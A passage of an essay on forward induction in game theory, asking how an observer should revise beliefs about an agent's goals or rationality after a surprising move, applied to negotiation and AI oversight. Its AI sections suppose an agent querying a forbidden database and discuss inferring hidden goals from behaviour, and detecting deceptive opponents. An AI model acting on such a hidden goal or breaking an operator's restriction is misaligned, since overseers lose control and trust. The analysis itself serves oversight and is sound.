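The symbol ∞ means that the assumption holds at every level of sophistication. B\*(T) means that T is true, that all players are certain of it at every point, that they are certain of each other's certainty, and so on. In the first formula, T doesn't appear in the inner CSB^∞(R), so players keep their beliefs about rationality even when they see evidence against T. In the second, B\*(T) requires players to keep believing T whatever they see.

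The order does not always matter. Catonini (2018), in *On non-monotonic strategic reasoning*, proves that in games where everyone sees all earlier moves, both procedures predict the same outcomes if the theory is only about which path the game will follow. Suppose Bob's theory had been that Ann wouldn't offer a bribe, with no account of why. It would fail under either order, because after a bribe he could suppose that a rational Ann had expected him to accept. His original theory survived under the second order only because it included a claim about what Ann expected to happen after a bribe. To justify treating an off-path action as irrational, an observer therefore needs a well-supported view of what the agent expected to follow from that action, not just a forecast of the agent's behaviour.

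### Announcements and conventions

Catonini gives a reason for each order. Bob might give priority to his theory if there is a social convention that public officers report bribes, and everyone believes it always holds in such situations. It would be hard for him to imagine that Ann hadn't heard of the convention or thought he was an exception, so he might find it easier to believe that she is irrational.

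Suppose instead that people don't generally think public officers are incorruptible, but Bob has announced that he would report a bribe. If Ann offers one anyway, the natural conclusion is that she didn't take him seriously. Catonini extends this to agreements that nobody can enforce. Since players give up nothing by making such an agreement, he thinks that when one of them acts against it, the others are more likely to doubt that she believed in it than to doubt that she is rational. He also suggests an example from financial markets, where traders may assume that everyone is relying on the same public news. If one trades in a way that the news can't explain, the others may suspect that she has different information before they suspect that she is irrational.

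These are judgements about plausibility, and Catonini presents them as such, but they suggest a general principle that an observer should first give up whichever belief had less support before the surprise.

A theory can also have several parts with different amounts of support, and an observer can rank those as well. In another of Catonini's examples, Ann and Bob want a third player, Cleo, to stay out of a game. They promise her a certain payoff if she stays out, and threaten to respond in a way that is bad for her if she enters. If she enters, she chooses one of two versions of the game, and Ann and Bob have to respond without knowing which. The payoffs after she enters are:

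| Version | Cleo's best possible payoff | Cleo's payoff if they carry out the threat | Ann's and Bob's payoffs if they carry out the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1 each |
| Second | 8.1 | 0 | 0 each |

Suppose the promise is worth 4 to Cleo, and she enters anyway. Ann and Bob might conclude that she believed the promise but not the threat. She turned down 4, so she can't be hoping for 3.9 and must have chosen the second version. In that version, carrying out the threat would leave Ann and Bob with nothing, although other responses could give them 1 each. The threat is therefore not credible and doesn't deter her.

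If the promise is worth only 3.6 and Cleo still enters, she might be hoping for 3.9 in the first version, where Ann and Bob could reasonably carry out the threat. The threat is therefore credible enough to keep her out. The smaller promise works better than the larger one because turning down the larger one would reveal more about what she was aiming for. This conclusion depends on keeping the theory's assumption that she believed the promise while giving up its assumption that she believed the threat.

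### Leaving the surprise unexplained

An observer could also decline to draw any conclusion from a surprising move. Perea's concept of common belief in future rationality requires a player to believe, at every point, that the others will choose rationally from then on, that they believe the same of everyone else, and so on. It places no conditions on how the player explains past moves.

*Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* applies this to the game in which player 1 gives up a guaranteed payoff of 3 to reach a stage where both players choose simultaneously. Player 1 chooses between *c* and *d*, and player 2 chooses between *e*, *f* and *g*, of which *g* is never rational. Under forward induction, player 2 concludes that player 1 hoped he would choose *g*. Only *d* could then give her more than 3, so he expects *d* and replies with *f*. Under belief in future rationality,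 he can treat her first move as a mistake and still think she expects him to avoid *g*. That expectation makes *c* her best choice, so he replies with *e*.

There is a good case for the second approach. Under forward induction, player 2 attributes to player 1 a way of thinking that player 2 would not accept himself. Players who believe in future rationality can keep believing, whatever happens, that everyone reasons as they do.

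Belief in future rationality is also easier to apply, because the observer only needs to consider agents who reason the same way she does, and a model with finitely many types is enough. An observer who uses forward induction has to consider every belief the agent might hold, and the previous section showed that leaving some out can reverse the conclusion.

Finally, it is less sensitive to how thoroughly the players reason. Perea shows that forward induction gives the right answer only if the players eliminate every strategy they can in each round. If player 2 rules out *g* in the first round but overlooks that continuing and then choosing *c* is worse for player 1 than taking the 3, he eventually settles on *e* instead of *f*. Two observers using forward induction could disagree because one of them missed a step. With Perea's own concept, a strategy overlooked in one round will be eliminated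 in a later one, and the result is the same.

The drawback is that the observer ignores evidence. In the outside-option game, Battigalli and De Vito find that a similar rule eliminates only the plan to enter and then play for the outcome worth less than staying out. In the negotiation, the supplier's agent may therefore submit either format. It may think that the buyer's agent meant to take the fallback but declined it by mistake, and will now submit the supplier's format.

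Belief in future rationality is also sensitive to details that seem irrelevant. Perea compares three versions of a game in which neither player sees the other's choice. In one, player 1 moves first; in another, player 2 does; in the third, they move at the same time. The players have the same information and payoffs in all three, and forward induction gives the same answer in each. Belief in future rationality allows different choices, because it requires a player to believe in the other's rationality only when the other moves at the same time or later.

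The two approaches often predict the same path of play, as forward and backward induction did in Reny's game and the Centipede. Perea conjectured that any outcome forward induction predicts is also possible under his concept. Catonini later proved a similar result for a closely related version of backward induction, in games where everyone sees all earlier moves.

### Slips as a device

In Selten's theory of trembling hands, every action has some small probability of happening by mistake. No point in the game therefore has probability zero, so an observer can use Bayes' rule to form definite beliefs even after a surprise. The theorist calculates the players' beliefs, lets the probabilities of mistakes shrink towards zero, and keeps the beliefs that remain in the limit. In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced sequential equilibrium, which consists of strategies and beliefs of this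 kind, with every player's strategy optimal at every point given those beliefs.

Blaming a slip is attractive because the observer can keep her view of what the agent wants, what it expects and how well it plans. She gives up only the belief that this action matched the plan. Battigalli and De Vito use the term "belief in continuation consistency" for the corresponding assumption that, whatever someone has done so far, they will follow their plan from now on. They prove that if everyone always believes this, and always believes that everyone plans well, the players' plans are those of backward induction in games where one player moves at a time, everyone sees all earlier moves and there are no relevant ties.

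Bob reported Ann because he thought her irrationality might last, which he would have no reason to think if he blamed a single slip. Applied to the bribery game and the negotiation, the different interpretations lead to these replies:

| Interpretation of the surprise | Bob's reply to the bribe | Supplier's agent's reply to the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A rational choice based on an unexpected belief | Accept | Submit the buyer's format |
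| A single slip | Accept | Submit the supplier's format |
| Lasting irrationality | Accept or report | Submit either format |

If Ann offered the bribe by accident, she would still prefer 1 to −1 once Bob accepted, so he can safely accept. In the negotiation, a buyer's agent that slipped would still expect the supplier's format to win, so the supplier's agent should insist on that format. An observer may therefore not need to decide whether an action was a slip or deliberate if the agent's next decision would be the same either way.

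If a theory explains unexpected actions as slips, it is hard to determine which slip occurred. Milchtaich (2026), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, argues that the beliefs in a sequential equilibrium can be largely arbitrary at points that the players don't expect to reach. A theorist can often choose whichever belief supports the desired strategy, even if the opposite belief is just as reasonable. He adds that such beliefs can't count as a convention among the players, because in equilibrium nobody reaches the points where they apply.

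In one of his examples, a dollar bill is hidden in a blue or a yellow box with equal probability. Player 1 knows where it is and offers to sell this information. Player 2 can pay the price and take the dollar, or refuse and guess. Guessing wins 50 cents on average, so the information is worth 50 cents. Yet under perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a looser relative of sequential equilibrium, player 1 may earn any amount from 0 to 50 cents. Suppose the equilibrium price is 10 cents. Player 2 would refuse to pay 20, because he would take the unexpected price as proof that the money is in the blue box. The equilibrium concept allows this belief even though a price of 20 cents is no evidence of where the money is.

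Milchtaich proposes that a player's strategy should be optimal under every explanation of the surprise that assumes no unnecessary departures from the expected strategies. Such strategies don't always exist, so he also defines a version that leaves some choices open. In the dollar example, this makes 50 cents player 1's only possible payoff.

However, Milchtaich accepts that the simplest explanation is not always the most convincing, and his example has the same structure as the negotiation. The buyer's agent was expected to take the fallback and, if the question of format ever came up, to submit the supplier's format. When it declines the fallback, the simplest explanation is that it has departed from this strategy once and will follow the rest of it. But no rational buyer's agent would decline the fallback and then submit the supplier's format, so it is more plausible that the agent has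 departed twice, by declining and by planning to submit its own format. Milchtaich suggests preferring explanations in which nobody uses a strategy that is certain to be worse than another. With that addition, his approach agrees with forward induction in this case.

### Priority to caution

A cautious player never rules out any move by the others. Suppose two contracts pay the same if a supplier delivers, but only one pays compensation if the supplier doesn't. A player who is certain of delivery could rationally sign either. A cautious player signs the one with compensation because the other is weakly dominated, meaning it never does better and sometimes does worse.

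Caution can conflict with forward induction. A surprising action might fit a player who reasons at a high level about others but is not cautious, or one who is cautious but reasons at a lower level. In 2021, Heifetz and colleagues proposed prudent rationalizability, which resolves such conflicts in favour of caution. De Vito (2025), in *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle*, interprets this as another order of epistemic priority. If no prudently rationalizable strategy could explain the surprising action, the observer still believes that the player is cautious, but gives up the belief that her strategy would survive ordinary forward-induction reasoning.

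De Vito represents caution using infinitesimals, which are numbers greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. A player cautiously believes a hypothesis E if she considers every strategy that fits E infinitely more likely than all the strategies that don't fit it. In symbols, for every strategy s in E,

P(not E) / P(s) is infinitesimal or zero

If a cautious player also gives positive probability to every strategy that doesn't fit E, no possible move by the others has probability zero. Bayes' rule then applies after any surprise, and the relative sizes of the infinitesimals determine the order of priority. De Vito requires players to hold each cautious belief as long as the evidence doesn't contradict it, as with strong belief. He proves that the surviving strategies are exactly those left after repeatedly eliminating weakly dominated ones.

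De Vito shows that observers still follow forward induction in attributing to others the highest level of sophistication consistent with their behaviour, but the lowest level now requires caution as well as rationality. The observer can therefore learn from choices that would be unremarkable under ordinary forward induction. If an agent signs the contract without compensation, the observer has to look for a reason, such as a difference between the contracts that she hadn't noticed. But if the agent is simply not cautious, the observer may infer a reason that doesn't exist.

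### Choosing an order for an AI agent

The bribery game has a close parallel in the supervision of AI agents. Suppose an operator tells an agent to finish a report without using a restricted database, and warns it that any attempt to use the database will end the task. She believes that the agent wants to finish the report and expects the warning to be carried out. Then the agent queries the database. If she gives priority to the assumption that the agent is rational, she concludes that it didn't expect the warning to be carried out, or that it wanted something other than to finish the report. If she gives priority to her beliefs about its goal and expectations, she concludes that it is reasoning badly or malfunctioning.

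By Catonini's distinction, if the warning was a single sentence in the agent's instructions, it resembles Bob's announcement, and the operator should readily believe that the agent gave it little weight. If the agent had met the same warning thousands of times in training, and attempts had always ended the task, the warning would be more like a convention, and the operator would have more reason to suspect a fault.

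The evidence for a theory about an AI agent varies in strength. The agent's own statement about what it wants or expects is usually the weakest, because the agent could easily make the same statement whatever its goals. It deserves more weight if the agent's past statements have matched its later actions. A published specification, in which a developer describes how its models should behave, is better evidence of the developer's intentions than of the agent's goals. An observer should rely on it only as far as she has evidence that training produced the intended behaviour in situations like the present one.

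A long record is good evidence of what an agent does in familiar situations, provided that the developer hasn't since replaced or retrained the model. But it may show little about what the agent expects to happen when it does something new. If the buyer's agent had taken the fallback in 500 earlier negotiations, the supplier's agent would have had good reason to predict that it would do so again. But the record would not show whether the buyer's agent took the fallback because it expected to lose the argument over formats or because nobody had yet asked it to push for its own format. As with Bob's theory that Ann wouldn't offer a bribe, the prediction alone would give no reason to call the refusal irrational.

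The observer has to compare this support with the evidence that the agent handles similarly difficult decisions well. If the buyer's agent almost always makes correct comparisons when they are as simple as the one in the negotiation, the supplier's agent should trust the buyer's agent's rationality over any earlier statement that it would accept the supplier's format. If the buyer's agent often makes mistakes when planning several moves ahead, a theory based on extensive testing could deserve priority over the assumption of rationality in games that require such planning.

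The order in which an observer gives up beliefs can therefore differ between decisions by the same agent, and between parts of the same theory. She might trust the agent's simple comparisons most, then her account of its goals, then her account of its expectations, and its ability to plan ahead least. If two beliefs have about equal support, she can look for a reply that would be best whichever is true, as Milchtaich recommends. Bob has such a reply if he is unsure only whether the action was a slip or a deliberate choice. The supplier's agent has none, because each format is the best reply to one interpretation and the worst reply to the other.

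It also helps to settle the order before the agent acts. After seeing the refusal, the supplier's agent can defend either format by choosing the order that supports it, and it has an incentive to choose the order that favours its own format.

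## Inferring goals when slips are possible

An observer who uses forward induction revises her view of an agent's goals only if she was unsure of them from the start. In the negotiation, the supplier's agent knew both companies' payoffs and never had reason to revise its view of them. After the refusal, it revised only its beliefs about which format the buyer's agent expected to win and planned to submit.

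### Payoff types

In Battigalli and Siniscalchi's framework, a player knows her own payoff type, but the others never observe it during the game. To keep believing that a player is rational after an unexpected move, an observer has to find a combination of type, plan and expectations that would make the move a best choice, and there may be several such combinations.

Suppose the supplier's agent knows that the buyer's company may have decided to get rid of spreadsheets, so the fallback is worth either 2 or 0 to the buyer's agent. If it is worth 2, the usual inference from the refusal holds. If it is worth 0, the buyer's agent gains by declining it even if it is certain the supplier's format will win.

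Both explanations are consistent with the buyer's agent being rational, but they call for opposite replies. The supplier's agent should submit the buyer's format if the refusal shows confidence, and insist on its own if the refusal shows only a dislike of spreadsheets. It should insist if there is more than a one-quarter chance that the buyer's agent dislikes spreadsheets and still expects to lose the argument over formats, but forward induction does not provide that probability.

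### The intuitive criterion

In 1987, In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed a test, the intuitive criterion, for a simple case in which the observer is unsure only of the other player's type. A sender who knows her type chooses a message, and a receiver who doesn't know it responds. Everyone expects a particular equilibrium outcome, in which some messages are never sent. To test the outcome, an analyst takes one of those unused messages and goes through these steps:

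1. For each type of sender, find the most she could get by sending the message, provided the receiver's response is sensible under some belief about her type.
2. Rule out every type for whom even this is less than her payoff in the expected outcome.
3. Work out how the receiver might respond if he believes the sender is one of the remaining types.
4. Reject the outcome if some type would gain from the message under all of those responses.

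In symbols, the second step rules out type θ after message m if

u\*(θ) > max u(θ, m, a), over all responses a that are best under some belief

where u\*(θ) is the type's expected payoff in the original outcome.

For example, suppose a used machine is equally likely to be sound, and worth 8, or faulty, and worth 2. Buyers compete for it, so they pay what they think it is worth on average, which is 5. The seller knows its condition and could offer a warranty, which would cost her 1 in repairs if the machine is sound and 6 if it is faulty. The example ignores the value of the warranty itself to buyers. No seller offers one, because buyers would take the offer as a sign of a fault and pay only 2.

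A seller could get at most 8 for a machine under warranty. A seller with a faulty machine would keep 2 after repairs, less than the 5 she gets now, so buyers can rule her out. A seller with a sound machine would keep 7. Buyers who see a warranty should therefore conclude that the machine is sound and pay 8. Sellers of sound machines would then offer warranties, so the original outcome fails the test.

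Battigalli and Siniscalchi restate the criterion in terms of strong belief. The receiver's working hypothesis is that the sender is rational, expects the usual responses to the usual messages, and expects him to respond rationally. He keeps this hypothesis after an unexpected message, so he can revise only his view of her type.

That is a demanding assumption. Cho and Kreps acknowledged that their test gives a departure "a very specific meaning (a conscious attempt to break that equilibrium)". An observer who infers an AI agent's goal in this way needs reason to think the agent knew what it would have got by doing the usual thing. She may have one if the agent has handled the same situation thousands of times, but she is unlikely to if the agent is facing it for the first time.

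### Agents that revise beliefs about each other's preferences

A player can reason well about a surprising move and still choose the wrong explanation. *An abstract approach to reasoning about games with mistaken and changing beliefs* (Löwe and Pacuit, 2008) models artificial agents, such as computer game characters, that run backward induction on each of their turns. Each agent reasons from its own beliefs about what the others want, what they think it wants, and so on. These beliefs may be false and may change at any move.

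In their example, Walter is married to Sue and is having an affair with Mary, Sue's best friend. He depends on Sue's money and wants nothing to change. He believes that Sue would end her friendship with Mary if she found out. Mary correctly believes that Sue would forgive her. She also wrongly believes that Walter would leave Sue if she pressed him, and she gives him an ultimatum.

Walter had predicted that she wouldn't. He keeps his correct view of what Mary wants and concludes that she must be mistaken about what he wants. He still assumes that she expects to lose Sue's friendship if the affair comes out, so he predicts that she will keep quiet if he refuses. He refuses, and Mary then revises her view of his preferences and tells Sue, who throws Walter out and stays friends with Mary.

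Another explanation would fit the ultimatum as well as Walter's did. With the preferences that Löwe and Pacuit assign, Mary would also have given the ultimatum if she had known exactly what Walter wanted and had expected Sue to forgive her. She would have reasoned that she would tell Sue if he refused, and that he would rather leave Sue than lose both women. If Walter had settled on this explanation, his best reply would have been yes, and he would have kept Mary. Löwe and Pacuit's model records how beliefs change but doesn't determine how they should. They leave it to whoever applies the model to choose a revision rule and decide whether the agents are rational.

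### Weighing a different goal against a slip

Up to this point, an observer has either kept the assumption of rationality or given it up. She can instead assign a probability to each explanation. Suppose she expects an agent to have goal A, with a probability of 0.95, but thinks there is a 0.05 probability that it has another goal, B. She then sees an action that an agent with goal B would take with a probability of 0.8. An agent with goal A would take it only by a slip, with probability s. By Bayes' rule,

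P(B | action) = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × s)

The table shows the result for several slip rates, after one such action and after three independent ones.

| Slip rate s | Probability of B after one action | After three independent actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 0.042 | 50% | 99.7% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 77% |

The same action is strong evidence of a different goal if the agent rarely slips, but fairly weak evidence if it often does. As the slip rate approaches zero, the probability of B given the action approaches 1, which is the conclusion of forward induction. This assumes that the initial probability of B stays at 0.05 as the slip rate falls. In practice, an observer who uses forward induction assumes that this particular slip is much rarer than the unexpected goal.

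The relevant slip rate is the probability of this action under goal A, not the agent's overall error rate. Suppose an agent makes mistakes 20% of the time, spread evenly over ten different wrong actions. Each wrong action has a probability of 2%, and seeing one raises the probability of B to 68%. But mistakes are often not spread evenly. If an instruction is ambiguous, most of the agent's errors may come from the same misreading.

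An observer may also be unsure of the slip rate. If she thinks 0.01 and 0.2 are equally likely, whatever the agent's goal, she should use their average, 0.105, which gives B a probability of 29%. This is much closer to the 17% for an error-prone agent than to the 81% for a reliable one. So she needs good evidence that slips are rare before she can infer much from a single action.

*Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) reports the same problem in an agent built for a competition that includes bargaining. The agent estimates its opponent's discount factor, which measures how much the opponent values a later payoff compared with an immediate one. A single offer moved the estimate from 0.819 to 0.92. The developers then pulled each update back towards the earlier probabilities, which reduced the average error from 0.053 to 0.023 against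 an opponent whose true discount factor was not among the values the agent considered.

If the observer is a language model, giving it such estimates explicitly may help. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested language models in repeated games and found it easier to show that the models used information they were given about an opponent than that they inferred such information from play.

### Why copies of a model are not independent witnesses

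At a slip rate of 0.2, three repetitions raise the probability of B from 17% to 77%, because the probability of three slips in a row is 0.008. This calculation multiplies the slip rates, which is valid only if the slips are independent. Three copies of one model share the same parameters, so any flaw in one is present in all three. If they all take the surprising action after reading the same confusing instruction, the three actions may result from the same mistake.

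Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has a flaw that makes every copy with goal A take the action. Without the flaw, each copy with goal A slips independently about 11% of the time. A single copy still slips 20% of the time overall, but the probability that all three slip is now about 10% instead of 0.8%. Even if copies with goal B still act independently, the probability of B after all three have taken the action is only 21%. If copies always act alike whichever goal they have, the second and third actions add no evidence, and the probability of B stays at 17%.

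Running more copies can still show whether the action was a rare accident of random sampling or something the model tends to do in that situation. But the tendency could come from a goal or a flaw. To tell these apart, the observer needs a situation in which they would lead to different actions. For example, she could rewrite the confusing instruction but leave in place everything that would tempt an agent with goal B.

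One action in a well-chosen situation can reveal more about an agent's goal than several actions in less informative ones. If an action has a probability of 0.8 under B and 0.01 under A, seeing it once multiplies the odds in favour of B by 80. Three independent actions, each with a probability of 0.8 under B and 0.2 under A, multiply the odds by only 64 in total. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) applies this idea to a robot that plays games with people. The robot continually updates its estimate of the person's strategy and steers the game towards "Critical Decision Points", where the person's choice reveals most about their goal.

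### When to respond defensively

An observer may need to act before she knows whether the agent slipped. Let F be the cost of wrongly suspecting an agent that has goal A, for example by stopping useful work. Let M be the cost of wrongly trusting an agent that has goal B, and assume that the right response to either agent costs nothing. If B has probability p, trusting the agent has an expected cost of p × M, and a defensive response has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. The defensive response is therefore better when

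p > F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If wrongly trusting the agent is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 10%. At that threshold, the observer should respond defensively to the agent with a slip rate of 0.2, even though there is an 83% chance that it slipped. She should do the same after a single surprising action at any slip rate below about 0.38.

If wrongly trusting the agent is 30 times as bad, the threshold is about 3%. This is below the 5% probability she gave B at the start, so she should have taken the precaution before anything surprising happened.

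She may also have a better option than trusting or stopping the agent. With a probability of 17% and M nine times F, the expected loss is about 1.6F from trusting it and about 0.8F from stopping it. Checking the agent's records would be better than either if it settled the question with a loss of 0.2F.

A slip may require a response. If an agent accidentally deletes files 20% of the time, its operator should restrict its access whatever its goal. The cause of the deletions still affects which remedy will work, because clearer instructions may prevent a slip but probably won't stop an agent whose goal is to delete the files.

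### Noisy rationality

The slip rate in these examples did not depend on how costly the slip was to the agent. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour often assume that costly errors are rarer. Their field is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes behaviour and estimates the reward function, a numerical description of the goal, that the behaviour serves. In the standard model of noisy rationality, also called the Boltzmann model, the probability of action a in situation x is

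P(a | x) = exp(β Q(x, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(x, a′))

Q(x, a) measures how well action a serves the agent's goal, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. The rationality coefficient, β, determines how strongly the agent favours better actions. When β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and as β increases, the agent comes closer to always choosing the best action.

In the negotiation, a buyer's agent that declines the fallback while certain that the supplier's format will win gives up a payoff of 2 for a payoff of 1. Under the model, this mistake has probability 1/(1 + e^β), which is 27% when β is 1 and 0.7% when β is 5. If the fallback were worth 10, the probability would be about 0.01% even with β at 1. So the more an agent gave up, the harder it is to explain its action as a slip, which is also why a refused fallback is informative under forward induction.

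The same model can instead be used to keep the assumed goal fixed and revise the estimate of the person's rationality, β. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) programmed a small drone to fly past a walking person. The drone assumes that she is heading for a known destination but treats β as uncertain. If she walks straight there, higher values of β become more probable, and the drone predicts a narrow path. If she swerves, lower values become more probable, the predicted positions spread out, and the drone keeps a greater distance.

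Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated the drone's flight around them. They compared their method, which updates β, with two versions that kept β fixed, one at a high value and one at a low one. In one setting, people had to walk around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about. The drone that updated β almost always kept a safe distance, while the other two came closer and took longer to reach their target. In another setting, people walked to a destination missing from the drone's list. All three drones kept similar distances, but the one that updated β was several seconds faster.

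A person who avoids spilt coffee isn't being irrational, so Fisac and colleagues call β "model confidence". It measures how well the robot's model explains the person's movements, not how well she reasons. They add that the robot should ideally update β and the goal together. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) do this for several people at once, making predictions 125 times a second. Their robot keeps a probability for each combination of goal and β, so neither always takes priority.

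Suppose a robot in a shop thinks there is a 95% chance that a customer wants milk, which is on the left, and a 5% chance that she wants bread, which is on the right. Independently of what she wants, it thinks there is a 90% chance that she is attentive and turns the wrong way 1% of the time, and a 10% chance that she is distracted and does so 40% of the time. If she turns right, the probability that she wants bread rises to about 51%, and the probability that she is distracted rises to 44%. If she turns right again at the next aisle, the probability that she wants bread rises to 75%, and the probability that she is distracted falls to 28%. The robot should therefore consider both explanations after one unexpected turn, but repeated turns in the same direction favour the explanation that she wants bread.

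However, the robot can only choose among the goals on its list. If the customer wants eggs, which are at the back of the shop, her actions may fit neither milk nor bread, and the robot will conclude that she is distracted. So when an observer rates someone's rationality as low, the only reason may be that the observer's list of goals is too short.

Noisy rationality also fails as a model when errors are systematic. If a smoker wants to quit but lights a cigarette every morning, each cigarette is, under the model, further evidence that she wants to smoke. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) raise this problem and ask whether an observer could instead estimate an agent's goals and its way of reasoning together, without assuming much about either.

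### Three descriptions of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that she could not, even if she knew the agent's whole policy, meaning what it would do in every situation. They describe an agent as a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into a policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. They single out three ways of decomposing a policy:

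| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Rational: always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else |
| Anti-rational: always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else |
| Indifferent: follows the policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

For the buyer's agent, the first describes an agent that wanted to decline and did. The second describes one that wanted to accept but always does the opposite of what it wants. The third describes one that wanted nothing and declined anyway. All three predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no further observation could tell them apart.

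Choosing the simplest description may not lead an observer to a reasonable one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A program that contains the policy needs only a few more lines to produce any of these three pairs, so they are about as simple as a description of the agent can be. A description that people would find reasonable, such as "wants a good price but is too impressed by the first offer", also has to specify the size and form of the bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a proof, that such a description will usually be more complex.

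Reversing both the planner and the reward function provably hardly changes the complexity in programming languages that can express such basic operations briefly. Simplicity therefore can't even distinguish an agent's goals from their exact opposites.

So behaviour alone cannot justify forward induction. An observer who assumes that the agent is rational has chosen a planner in advance, and nothing the agent does could rule out the anti-rational description.

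Forward induction needs a restriction on goals as well as an assumption of rationality. If the observer allows every possible reward function, every action is rational, because the agent may have wanted to do it. Rationality would then be consistent with any surprise, but assuming it would not help her predict anything. The supplier's agent could make a prediction only because it considered a short list of payoffs, in which the fallback was worth 2 or perhaps 0.

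Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this is "no reason for despair". An observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which concern the reward function or the planner and can't be derived from observation. People make such assumptions all the time when they judge each other's preferences and irrationality. Their judgments often agree, so they must share some assumptions.

The theorem applies equally to other explanations of a surprising action. An observer who calls an action a slip also assumes a goal that the action failed to serve and a planner that usually serves it. With an AI agent, she may have evidence besides behaviour, such as a record of what its developers rewarded in training. This can help justify considering fewer goals, but she still has to assume something about how training shapes goals.

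If the observer already knows what the agent does in familiar situations, all three decompositions give her the same forecast, but they differ on what would happen if the agent changed. If its developers made it better at pursuing its goals, the rational version would keep declining, while the anti-rational version would start accepting.

### What behaviour can rule out

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an observer could predict about an agent under strong assumptions about its goals and reasoning. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility and that the observer can see this utility, for example as a training score. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it. The observer cannot see the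 agent's internal model of cause and effect, but Bellot and colleagues cite earlier results that agents able to adapt to enough different changes in their environment must have learned such a model.

In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. It has exact information on how patients respond to each and how the responses relate to blood pressure. It then has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. In the original data, 40% of patients had this level. All of them did well on treatment 1, but only half did well on treatment 0.

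An observer might expect the AI to choose treatment 1, but the patients who naturally had this blood pressure may have differed from the others in some hidden way that also affected their response. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both fit all the data. Treatment 1 is better for the new patients under one model, and treatment 0 is better under the other. The observer doesn't know which model the AI has learned, so a choice of treatment 0 may surprise her, but it isn't evidence that the AI slipped or has a different goal.

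She can rule out a decision only if it would be worse under every causal model that fits the data. When she has no other information about the patient, the condition for treatment 1 to rule out treatment 0 is

E₁ × P > E₀ × P + (1 − P)

P is the proportion of patients who naturally had the blood pressure in question, and E₁ and E₀ are the average results of the two treatments for them, on a scale from 0 to 1. The observer doesn't know how the remaining patients would respond at this blood pressure, so she has to assume the worst result for them under treatment 1 and the best under treatment 0. With E₁ = 1, E₀ = 0.5 and P = 0.4, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.8, so she can't rule out treatment 0. She could if P were above two thirds. Behaviour is therefore a better guide to a new situation when the agent has often met similar conditions.

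If the observer and the agent know only that something has changed, but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much behaviour she has seen. Weaker assumptions about the agent also make prediction harder. If the agent overlooks small differences in utility, a decision has to be worse by more than the amount it overlooks before the observer can rule it out. If the agent pursues a proxy for the observed utility, more preferences are possible, and if there is no known connection between the proxy and that utility, the observer again can't rule out any decision.

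Bellot and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about some intentions. Under a standard definition, a decision is fair if the AI believes that the person affected would have fared equally well as a member of another group. They prove that behaviour alone can never show that an AI intends to be unfair in this sense, because its behaviour is always compatible with a causal model in which its decisions are fair.

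### Opponents outside the observer's models

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the explanations the observer has listed, even if none of them is any good. Suppose she has listed only goals A and B, and gives B a probability of 5%. She then sees a record that has a probability of one in a million under her model of B and one in a billion under her model of A. The probability of B rises to 98%. But an agent with goal B would typically produce a record with a probability of about one in a hundred under her model of B. The record she saw is highly unusual even for that goal, so she should suspect that the agent has neither.

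Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, built agents that check for this. They start from the premise that a player who reasons about others to a limited depth can't correctly model someone who reasons more deeply. The deeper player can exploit this by behaving like one of the types the other expects. The victim updates its beliefs correctly by Bayes' rule but becomes increasingly confident in the wrong type.

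Alon and colleagues add a detector that compares the opponent's behaviour with what the agent's model predicts. If the two don't match, the agent stops relying on its beliefs about the opponent and switches to an "out-of-belief" policy, which deters the opponent with a credible threat. The agent can do this without identifying the opponent or how the deception works.

The detector was tested in two repeated games. In one, a sender proposes how to divide some money, and both players get nothing if the receiver rejects the offer. In the other, one player's gain is the other's loss, and only one of them knows the payoffs. The detector led to more equal outcomes and less exploitation of opponents by players who reasoned more deeply.

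This lets the observer give up her whole list of models instead of revising her view of the agent's goals or rationality. But the mismatch doesn't show that the agent is hostile, because an honest agent of an unfamiliar kind would also fit none of her models. Alon and colleagues warn that an oversensitive detector would flag deception where there is none. They suggest that an observer in this position could explore to build a new model of the agent, or act defensively if losing would be too harmful.

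## Moves made in the expectation of being interpreted

If a woman loads skis onto her car, a neighbour can infer that she is going to the mountains, even if she doesn't know that anyone is watching. Or she may load them in full view because she wants him to realise that the house will be empty and keep an eye on it. He draws the same conclusion in both cases, but her plan depends on it only in the second case.

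Forward induction can likewise serve for diagnosis or for communication. In diagnosis, an observer works out which goal or belief would make an action sensible, whether or not the agent expected an audience. In communication, the agent chooses the action because it expects the observer to interpret it. Only communication depends on the fifth premise of the argument for forward induction, and it is also riskier for the agent. A buyer's agent that declines the fallback purely as a signal ends up with a mismatch if the supplier's agent doesn't recognize the signal.

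### Burning money

Game theorists have studied this sort of communication through an argument called burning money. Eric van Damme published a version in 1989, and Ben-Porath and Dekel developed it independently in *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice* (1992).

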